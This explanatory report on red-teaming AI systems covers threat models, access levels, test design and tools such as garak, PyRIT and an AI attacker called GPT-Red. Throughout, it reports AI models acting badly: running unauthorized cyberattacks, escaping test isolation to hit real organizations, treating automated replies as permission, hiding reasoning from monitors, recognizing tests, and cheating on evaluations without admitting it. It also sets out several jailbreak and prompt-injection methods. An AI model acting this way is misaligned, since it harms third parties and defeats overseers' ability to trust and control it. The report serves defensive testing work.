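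In the best-known example of an unexpected finding, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes replied during red-teaming in an imitation of the user's voice, although it was supposed to keep to a preset one. Ahmad and colleagues give this as an example of discovering a new risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company asked testers to explore the model's capabilities, look for novel risks, and stress-test its safeguards. In the fourth phase of red-teaming, 65 testers held real-time conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app.

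An obvious threat model for a talking AI is a fraudster who asks it to imitate someone, and the matching test is to request imitations and check that the model refuses. GPT-4o could have refused every such request and still imitated a user's voice unprompted during an ordinary conversation. A judge who read only the transcript would have missed this because the problem was in the audio. To find it, someone had to talk to the model normally and feel free to report that it had done something odd.

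The case for open-ended testing here is good but incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues don't specify what instructions the testers who found the imitation were following. OpenAI also lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks it evaluated, so the surprise was probably that the imitation happened without an attacker or a request. Once OpenAI knew about it, it could write a structured test to check whether the output departed from the preset voice.

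Finding such a failure may also take many conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* reports that more than 100 outside experts assessed the model. Suppose a model imitates the user in one conversation out of 500, a rate invented for illustration. A single tester who holds ten conversations has about a 2% chance of hearing it, while 65 testers who hold ten each have about a 73% chance that at least one of them will. A small company that has one employee test the model for an afternoon is unlikely to find rare failures this way.

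### How the choice of testers changes the threats

In open-ended testing, testers rely largely on their own knowledge, rather than a threat model, to decide what to look for. Even in structured testing, the contents of the threat model depend on what its writers know.

The company's own staff know the product and can start before outsiders have access. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using internal teams where legal or intellectual-property concerns make outside testing impractical. But employees often share the assumptions behind the product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that internal teams may never recommend against releasing a model because of conflicting interests, while outside teams may do so but often lack the power to stop the release. None of the six exercises in the paper led to a decision not to release the model.

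Experts notice harms that other people miss. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons. For the email assistant, a lawyer who knows stock-market rules might point out that sending unpublished financial results to the wrong colleague can be serious even if they never leave the company. But choosing the experts already involves guessing what the threats are, so a company that hires only security specialists will probably get a list of security problems.

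Knowledge of a language or region can matter just as much. In Vietnam, where a large share of people have the surname Nguyen, the assistant might pick the wrong recipient far more often than in an English-speaking office. A tester from Vietnam would probably try this early. *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025) reports that members of the team speak 17 languages. Microsoft still decided that it needed outside help, and in July 2026 it announced an External Red Team Alliance, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents as an extension of that team.

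Through the alliance, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures, technical fields and types of attack. One gift was $25,000 to a lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*). The gifts are unrestricted, so they don't oblige the labs to test Microsoft's products. The specialist network is more likely than the gifts to change which threats Microsoft's own exercises consider, because its members can take part in them directly. The announcement is good evidence of what Microsoft thinks its internal team lacks, but it doesn't include any failures that the new testers have found.

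The people a system affects may know about dangers that neither staff nor experts have considered. Suppose one of the email company's customers is hiding from a violent former partner. She would worry that he might write to the company, mention details only a husband would know, and ask it to confirm her delivery address. He is neither the fraud gang nor the hired spy, and he wants only her address. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends involving marginalized people directly, and calls this challenging but possible. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the company is listening to teenagers about healthy interaction with AI. Listening is useful, but affected people would have more influence if they helped decide what counts as a failure.

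Asking people to provoke abuse aimed at their own group can also harm them. Ahmad and colleagues call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. A company can also ask affected people to help write the threat model and have others do the most unpleasant testing.

### Dividing the effort

A reasonable starting rule is to spend a third of the testing time on open-ended work, half on structured work, and the rest on following up surprises. With 30 tester-days, the email company would spend 10, 15 and 5. The open-ended testers should start first and work without seeing the draft threat model, so it doesn't steer them. They still need a description of the assistant and a way to record what they tried. When they find something, they should try to reproduce it and write one sentence about who could be harmed. If the harm looks serious, the company adds it to the threat model with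 a success criterion, and the structured testers measure how often it happens.

These proportions are a rule of thumb rather than a research result. A system with new abilities needs more open-ended testing because its owner has little experience of how it fails, while a small update to a familiar system needs less.

The company can also adjust the split as results come in, using the Good–Turing estimate. The company sorts the open-ended findings into types, then divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of findings. If 10 types have appeared once among 40 findings, the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is roughly 25%, and more exploration is probably worthwhile. If only 4 types have appeared once among 80 findings, the chance is about 5%. The estimate applies only while the testers continue to search in the same way. If they all repeat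 one easy trick, the estimate will fall even though most of the system remains unexplored, so a low figure is a reason to try different testers before stopping.

The company is doing too little open-ended testing if the threat model still looks the same after several rounds, or if customers and employees keep reporting kinds of failure it doesn't include. The company may notice the problem earlier in testers' notes, where frequent remarks like "strange, but out of scope" probably mean the scope is too narrow.

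Too much open-ended testing produces a long list of odd results that nobody can reproduce or rank. The clearest sign of this problem is that the company can't say how many times anyone tried to steal the customer list, even though it ranked that threat first.

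## Setting up the system to be tested: version, safeguards and surroundings

The email company could give both open-ended and structured testers the bare language model, the assistant with its outgoing filter switched off, or the finished product in a copy of the office network. The *access level* covers which version of the target system the testers get, which safeguards are on, and how far inside the system they can look. The surroundings also matter, because an assistant that reads email and opens files acts on whatever it finds there. If any of this differs from what the threat model describes, the results may be accurate for the system tested but not for the one in the threat model.

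### Four versions to test

Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access that a developer can give to outside testers. Restated as conclusions, their list looks like this:

| Version | What a result can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot, no safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | A claim about the finished product, or that the model lacks an ability |
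| Pre-release model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Whether the model itself refuses, and what later training has added to its abilities | A claim about the product with its filters and monitoring |
| Pre-release model with model and system safeguards | Whether refusals and filters together stop an attack | Whether the developer would notice an attacker and ban him |
| Released product | A claim about what users actually have | The decision to release it, which the developer has already made |

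The snapshot hasn't been trained to refuse requests, but it may not show the model at its most dangerous. The later training that teaches a model to refuse also makes it more useful. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models without this training are harder to use and generally don't show everything the finished model will be able to do. If a chemist can't get a working recipe out of the snapshot, the finished model might still provide one. A success with the snapshot is more informative, because the developer then knows that the ability exists and can plan safeguards for it.

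Early testing also can't find holes in safeguards that don't exist yet, a limit that OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) mentions. When red-teamers tested OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, they found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, could get past the defenses against sexual images. They could find this only because the defenses already existed, and OpenAI strengthened them before release.

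The released product is the only version that includes everything, such as bans and the staff who respond to alerts, but by then users are exposed to any flaws the testers find. A company can limit that exposure by releasing the product to a small group first. The email company could give the complete assistant to 20 employees for a month while the red team attacks it. It couldn't test the early snapshot anyway, because it buys its model from a developer.

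A developer can also update a model during the test without changing its name. Suppose the red team pursues 60 goals and reaches 9, the developer updates the model overnight, and the team then reaches 3 of 60 similar goals. The combined attack success rate is 10%, which describes neither the old version (15%) nor the new one (5%). Comparisons between models have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released.

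### Safeguards on or off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorization. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software the victim relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

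AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking, switched off. The 29.2% is therefore the model's rate in AISI's simulation without classifiers, not the rate for the released product. If the classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks that Astra would otherwise complete, the rate would fall to about 1.5%, and if they stopped half, it would fall to 14.6%. Both catch rates are hypothetical, and the real one can't be worked out from AISI's figure.

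The products might not even rank in the same order as the models. Suppose the classifiers stopped 95% of Astra's attacks but only half of Sol's, perhaps because Astra's were easier to spot. The product with Astra would then complete attacks in 1.5% of runs, and the product with Sol in about 3.2%.

Testers still have good reasons to switch safeguards off. A developer may give some customers a less restricted version, an attacker may find a way around the classifiers, and a later update may weaken them. If testers work only with safeguards on and no attack succeeds, they also may not know whether the model declined to attack or a classifier blocked its attempt. A model that keeps trying is much more worrying, because safety then depends entirely on the classifier.

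A single document can report results from different configurations. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it ran jailbreak tests directly on the model, without the product's other safeguards, and explains that these tests measure only one layer of defense. But it tested the model's behavior toward users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, it also ran the prompts with an additional safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Readers therefore have to check which safeguards were on for each figure.

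OpenAI reports that resistance to attacks hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If the email company's assistant runs on Astra, the company can reasonably take this as good news about the model, but not as a measurement of the assistant, which has its own standing instructions and filter.

To measure its own assistant, the company should test it with and without the filter. Suppose the red team reaches 12 of 50 goals (24%) with the filter off and 3 of 50 (6%) with it on. If the company had run only the test with the filter on, it wouldn't know how heavily it depends on the filter, and the sales staff might later persuade someone to relax the filter because it keeps blocking invoices. With only the other test, the company might delay the launch over attacks that the filter already stops. The 6% will be too low if the testers had no chance to adapt their attacks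 to the filter, as a real attacker would.

### How much the testers can see

A black-box tester sees no more of the system than an outside attacker would, but developers can give testers much more access. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the access they had given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's attempts since May 2025 to defeat the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails. AISI could also read the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of OpenAI's monitor models, and OpenAI disabled individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately. AISI produced more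 than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforces its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. They found that a false claim of human review could get material past an early classifier. They also built a sophisticated universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

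The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.50, and two blocked messages score 0.95 and 0.60. A black-box tester would learn only that both were blocked, while a tester who sees the scores would know that the second attack is closer to getting through and worth working on. When a jailbreak produces a vague answer, testers can put the same question to the helpful-only version and compare the answers, to judge whether the safeguards are still having some effect or the model simply doesn't know any more.

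An attack that succeeds with inside knowledge doesn't show that an outsider could manage it. OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have AISI's tools or information, and that OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. Late in the work, AISI set off many moderation flags while developing attacks that could evade the full system. An ordinary user who did this would probably be banned before finding one that worked. AISI therefore showed that universal jailbreaks existed, but not that a real attacker would have had time to find one.

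OpenAI found AISI's end-to-end testing of the complete product especially useful because it revealed configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that a team with only the bare model could not have found. CAISI first believed no attacker could exploit them, but when it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

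Almost all the detail about this work comes from the two companies, which have an interest in describing it as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute's tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. None of these sources compares the testers with an equally skilled team that had only black-box access, so readers cannot tell how many of the flaws such a team would have missed. The specific vulnerabilities and repairs are still reasonable evidence that fuller access helped. More developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

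The email company can show its testers its standing instructions and its filter's rules and scores, but not the inner workings of the model, which it doesn't own. The black-box round should come first, because testers can't forget what they have read. Its results apply to the attacker in the threat model, who knows only the assistant's general design. The team can then read the documentation and look for flaws that a more patient or better-informed attacker might find. It should report those results separately.

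### When a model recognizes the test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently than it does in use. AISI considered this the main limitation of its September results for Astra. A model might behave unusually well because it expects someone to grade it, or attack more freely because it concludes that the victims aren't real. AISI reviewed the transcripts and earlier incidents, and judged it "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

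According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 16% of samples. A checkpoint, or saved version, of GPT-5.5 did so in 43%.

The fall may not be progress, because Apollo could count only the cases in which Sol put its suspicion into words. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized just as many and mentioned them less often. The second explanation is plausible because models differ in how much their written reasoning reveals. OpenAI reports that Astra, Sol's successor, has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also revised its section on models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, to stress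 that it measures only the reasoning they write down.

How often a model recognizes a test also doesn't show how much recognition changes the results. To estimate that, testers have to compare its behavior in samples with and without signs of recognition. Suppose the email assistant leaks data in 10% of the samples where it mentions no test and in 2% of those where it does. If it mentions a test in 16% of samples, the overall leak rate is about 8.7% (0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 2%), so correcting for recognition raises the rate only slightly, to 10%. But the 10% may be too low if the assistant recognized some of the other tests without saying so. A better method is to vary the surroundings by running the same attacks in a crude test mailbox and in a realistic one.

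It is hard to remove every clue about where an agent is running. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from everything outside it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows how much an agent can learn about its surroundings, but not whether that knowledge would change its behavior in a safety test.

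The clues in an office test would probably be more ordinary, such as a mailbox with 12 messages, all from the same morning, and a contact called Test User. The company can instead create several months of invented mail, with newsletters, unfinished conversations and complaints about parking.

Simulated people can also distort a result. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a real company, someone might have said no, so the 29.2% figure depends partly on a reply the testers wrote in advance. The behavior is still worrying, because busy employees also send vague replies. But a team that wants to know how an assistant responds to a clear refusal has to include one in the test.

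### When a test reaches real systems

Testers can make surroundings more realistic by connecting the agent to the real internet, but then its mistakes can affect real people. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed a breach by AI agents. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed that they had escaped from an internal hacking test. The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered three organizations' systems without permission during evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security.

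These incidents support different conclusions. OpenAI's agents got past the isolation around them, so the breach is evidence of an ability to escape. The Anthropic case is much weaker evidence of this, because the testing environment was already open. It does show that a model pursuing the goal of a test may attack real organizations if it can reach them. But it leaves open whether the models would have done so in ordinary use, since a model that believes it is in an exercise may mistake a real company for part of it. Scores from such runs are also unreliable measures of hacking ability, because the models weren't attacking only the targets the evaluators had prepared.

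AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access while testing seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. On July 28, staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems, according to CyberScoop. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* attributes most of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

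OpenAI explains that AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI also disabled the classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

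AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior, but the agents' initiative still surprised it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He is right that the result is little evidence of how a product would behave with its classifiers on. But agents in the other 112 runs took no such action, so the setup alone can't explain what happened.

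The unclear instructions may have been part of the cause. AISI later tested Astra with revised instructions that restricted the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Clearer rules therefore didn't eliminate the behavior in Astra, although Mythos 5 might have responded differently.

Testers can avoid this danger by simulating the internet, as AISI did for Astra, but a simulation may contain more clues that it is a test. Protecting outsiders should usually take priority, because a company can't undo an attack on them, whereas it can state in its report that the assistant may have recognized the test.

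### When the test network makes the task easier

Mistakes can also change a result without harming anyone. AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the hardened network of a fictional research company, and did not deliberately plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But an error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.

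Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise". The models still had no login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence that they could take over this network from partly inside it, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in. The comparison with Sol should hold if all three models started from the same position. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting point inside the network and one outside.

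Two other test conditions affected the result: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

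Models sometimes reach their goal by unintended means, such as exploiting a flaw in the test environment. AISI calls this "cheating". Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. For example, an AI attacker testing the email assistant might find the list of invented customers in the judge's files and present it as stolen data. The judge would then record a success even though the assistant had leaked nothing.

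### A setup check for the email assistant

The company can settle most of these questions in one meeting. For the test of the outside attacker, its decisions might look like this:

| What to check | The company's setup | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The assistant it plans to launch, with the model version written down and updates frozen | One success rate could mix two different assistants |
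| Instructions and tools | Identical to the product, including the ability to send email | Without the sending tool, the assistant would look safe |
| Safeguards | All on for the main round; the outgoing filter off for a second round | The company could mistake the filter's success for the assistant's |
| Testers' knowledge | General design and published attacks at first; filter rules and scores later | Attacks that need inside knowledge could look like ones that anybody could carry out |
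| Mailbox | Several months of invented, realistic mail | The assistant might recognize the test |
| Requests for permission | A tester answers as the employee, and sometimes refuses | The assistant might treat an automatic reply as consent |
| Outgoing email | A closed mail server that catches every message | Real customers might receive the test emails |
| Judge's files | Stored where neither the assistant nor an AI attacker can read them | An attacker could "steal" the answers |

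To test the careless employee case, the company can keep the same version, tools and closed mail server. The mailbox should include two people called Anna and some long, untidy conversations. The people making the requests should know what an ordinary employee knows and nothing about the filter.

The team should do a dry run before the first attack. A tester sends a harmless email and checks that the assistant can find it, since a broken inbox would make every attack fail. With the filter off, he asks the assistant to send an invented customer record to the attacker's address and checks that it arrives on the closed server. He then turns the filter on and repeats the request to see whether the record is blocked. Finally, someone tries to connect from inside the test system to a harmless outside website that the company owns, and stops the exercise if the connection works. The programs and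 screens the testers will use need a similar check.

The team should repeat the dry run whenever it changes the setup, because even experienced evaluators make configuration mistakes. OpenAI published its system card for Astra on September 3, 2026, and 19 days later corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

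## The threat model built into testing software

Once the email company has a threat model and a working test copy of its assistant, it can choose software to run the attacks. CSET finds that every testing tool has its own threat model built in. That threat model comes from the developers' choices about which inputs the tool can send, which attacks it includes, how it responds to a refusal, and what it counts as a success.

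A program that can only type into a chat window can imitate a user but not an outsider who sends emails. A program that works through a fixed list of published attacks imitates someone who copies other people's methods and never adapts them. The scoring rule matters just as much. If the program scores replies with a classifier that only recognizes insults, an assistant could send a customer list to a thief in a polite email and still pass.

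### CSET's survey of 23 tools

CSET found its 23 resources through people who work in red-teaming, so the sample may not be typical of all testing software. Eighteen could run tests directly on a target system. The other five could help testers, for instance by generating prompts, but couldn't reach the target.

More than half of the 18 tools used an AI model as the judge. CSET found none that explicitly supported human scoring, and it found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. A company that wants a lawyer to assess its chatbot's legal advice would probably have to add that step itself.

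CSET places the tools between two extremes. A *benchmark-style tool* comes with attacks and scoring rules, so a team can start quickly and run many tests. But its threat model is largely fixed, and its attacks become dated unless a developer keeps adding new ones. Many existing tools have no active developer. An *evaluation harness* provides the software for running tests and leaves the attacks, data and scoring to its user. It can fit many more threat models, but someone has to write the missing parts. A team without programmers may have to accept whatever threat models the harness's developers included.

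### A run of garak

According to CSET, the typical benchmark-style tool is garak, a free program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that scans language models for weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe its four main parts in *garak*. The *generator* connects to the target, which can be anything that takes in text and returns text. *Probes* supply the attacks. Each is designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as writing malware or repeating training data, and some send thousands of prompts. *Buffs* alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. *Detectors* check the replies for signs of failure.

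To start a garak run, the user names the target and can also choose particular probes. If the user chooses none, garak runs all its probes and uses the detectors each probe recommends, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. It applies buffs only if the user asks for them. It then sends the prompts, scores the replies, and produces a full log, a shorter log of successful attacks, and a summary page.

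Most of garak's built-in threat model is in the probes. NVIDIA's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to state a probe's goal, the behavior it elicits, and whether default scans should include it. A user who keeps the defaults therefore accepts other people's decisions about which failures matter and how to recognize them. Some detectors only look for a telltale phrase, and Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector recognizes just one known problem.

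A standard scan assumes that the attacker can get text into a model's input and that the harm will be visible in its text output. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak doesn't address security problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls. If the email assistant can open files it doesn't need, a scan of its model won't reveal this.

### Is garak really static?

CSET writes that benchmark-style tools rely on a static dataset, so they may not be able to test how a system behaves over a conversation. This describes many of garak's probes, but its attack-generation module, atkgen, has included an AI attacker since 2024. The attacker writes each message in response to the target's last reply. The developers built it by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had provoked harmful replies. It drew toxic language from all seven models they tested,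 at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

CSET's description of garak was therefore too simple. But an adaptive attacker can still have the wrong goal for a particular threat model. The one in this test had learned to provoke toxic language, which is of little use for stealing a customer list.

NVIDIA has since added more features to garak. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a combination of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. According to Cankurt's *Garak*, version 0.15.0 added a multi-turn probe and a probe for testing the tools that AI agents can use. NVIDIA's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* explains an experimental feature that lets users select the behaviors to test and introduces a policy that sets out which traits a model should and shouldn't have. In principle, a bank could then count medical advice from its chatbot as a failure, while a hospital could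 allow it.

Derczynski and colleagues deny that garak is a benchmark. They argue that its results should vary with each user's configuration, and that whether a behavior is harmful can depend on the setting. Their disagreement with CSET is partly about the word "benchmark". They object to using garak's scores as a general measure of a model's security, whereas CSET uses the word for software that comes with attacks and scoring rules, as garak does.

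### A run of PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is Microsoft's software for red-teaming generative AI. It can use one AI model to attack another. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The user writes an objective, connects the target system, and sets up a scorer, which is PyRIT's name for the judge.
2. The attacker model writes a message. The user can add *converters* that alter it, for example by translating it.
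3. The target system replies.
4. The scorer decides whether the objective has been met.
5. If it hasn't, the attacker model reads the reply and writes another message. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

In the worked example in Microsoft's *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)*, the objective is to obtain instructions for making a firebomb, and an AI scorer checks whether the reply contains the steps. The user writes both the objective and the scorer's question, so PyRIT leaves much of the definition of harm to the user. Another Microsoft sample run had no scorer, and PyRIT listed the outcome as "undetermined". That is better than recording a failed attack, since nothing had checked the reply.

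The loop still assumes an attacker who can hold a conversation, read every reply and immediately try again. The email company's outsider can only send emails, and he sees only what the assistant sends back to him. The company could write a connection that delivers each of the attacker model's messages as an email. It would also have to hide any output the assistant doesn't email back from the attacker model, or the test would imitate someone with inside access.

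Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack* gives a default limit of 10 turns, but the company's threat model allows 20 emails per goal. If each email independently had a 5% chance of working, forgetting to change the default would cut the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 40%.

### A run of Inspect

CSET gives Inspect, from AISI, as an example of a typical evaluation harness. Inspect has a single interface for testing many kinds of AI system, but the red team must provide its own test data and write code for any custom test.

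The email company would start with a list of cases, each containing a malicious email, an employee's request, and the invented customer record that the attacker wants. A programmer would then write code to put the email into the test mailbox, pass the request to the assistant, and wait for it to finish. The scoring rule would check whether any message to the attacker's address on the closed mail server contains the record.

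The company could test for the careless employee with the same software but different cases and a different scoring rule. The cases would be ordinary requests, such as sending a file of figures to one of two people called Anna, and the rule would compare the actual recipient with a list of people allowed to receive the file.

Inspect has far fewer built-in assumptions about the attacker than garak, but it relies on the team being able to program and already knowing what it wants to test. A team that runs it with a downloaded set of jailbreaks adopts the threat model of whoever compiled them. The team's own code can also be wrong. If the scoring rule searches the text of outgoing emails but not attachments, the assistant could send the whole customer list as a spreadsheet and the test would record no leak.

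### Four tools compared in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested how much results depend on the tool. They compared garak and PyRIT with Giskard and CyberSecEval, running about 5,000 prompts in all against four language models. Giskard, made by a company of the same name, can tailor its attacks to a description of the system under test. Meta's CyberSecEval concentrates on insecure and malicious code.

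All four tools included jailbreaks, and their results for GPT-4o were very different:

| Tool | Number of jailbreak prompts | Success rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% |

A company using only Giskard would have concluded that GPT-4o resisted most jailbreaks, while one using only garak would have concluded the opposite. The tools used different attacks and judges, so the table doesn't show which rate was closest to the risk from real users.

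The mix of attacks also varied. Of garak's 3,947 prompts, 2,852 exploited biases about matters such as ethnicity, gender and religion, and only 252 asked for harmful code. An average over all the prompts would therefore mostly measure failures involving bias, even for a company that was worried about harmful code.

To check the judges, the researchers labeled more than 1,000 responses by hand. They found errors in all four tools. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in garak. The AI judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable overall than the fixed rules in the other two tools.

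Some rules made simple mistakes. One treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, even when the model had agreed to write unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon. AI judges made different mistakes. One classified half of a reply as harmful but passed the whole reply because the other half was a refusal. In a Giskard test, the judge marked a good refusal as a failure because it didn't offer a way to report problems, a requirement that an AI model had made up.

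These results date from the second half of 2024, and the 37% isn't an estimate for today's tools. The researchers tested version 0.9 of garak, while NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* covers a pre-release of version 0.17.2. That version can calculate confidence intervals for its results. In 2024, garak's probes were only in English, but the current documentation has a page on translation and another on measuring the quality of detectors. These changes don't prove that the judges have improved, and someone would have to label a new set of responses by hand to find out.

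The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is a more recent hands-on evaluation that concentrates on attacks against AI agents, but it covers only PyRIT. Some newer software is better suited to agents. Strands Agents, a kit for building them, includes a red-teaming tool whose judge considers the whole conversation and the record of the tools the agent used, according to Strands Agents. Such a judge could detect that an assistant had emailed a file to a stranger even if the assistant's reply didn't mention it.

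### What AI attackers learn

An AI attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* warns that the default attacker model may decline to play the attacker, in which case the test report lists the attack as errored. A team that counted these errors as attacks the assistant had resisted would overstate how robust the assistant is.

A team can instead train a model to attack, but the model will learn whatever its judge rewards. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker trained with a typical content-safety classifier may learn to provoke only profanity, even if the classifier also recognizes other harms. They gave their attacker an explicit goal each time, trained it on some of garak's goals, and tested it on others. Its success rate rose on the unfamiliar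 goals too. The garak detectors that scored its attempts at those goals weren't used in training, so the attacker can't simply have learned to fool them.

OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as it uses for the equivalent stage of training a production model. In each exercise, GPT-Red received a goal, such as stealing private data, and a place to put its attack, such as the body of an email. It could try drafts on a defender model before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked and followed the rules, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models learned from the results, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new attacks as the defenders improved.

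The researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders because attackers trained against a single defender in early experiments often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They let GPT-Red alter only one tool result, such as an email or search result, or a few unprotected files. It usually saw the user's latest message, and sometimes everything the defender did in response to a draft attack.

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, the researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had AI models write replacements to use against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human red-teamers with a single attempt, and better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still, with a substantially higher success rate than the human red-teamers.

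This is good evidence that GPT-Red can write a stronger attack once someone has decided where the attack goes and what it should achieve. The contest scenarios supplied both, so the comparison didn't test whether GPT-Red could have come up with either. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

CSET's claim that generative AI struggles with creativity now looks too broad, at least for writing attacks. During training, GPT-Red began to imitate the target's written reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. Another research group discovered this type of attack at about the same time. GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and canceled another customer's order. GPT-Red had a description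 of the machine and a simulation to practice on, which most outsiders wouldn't have.

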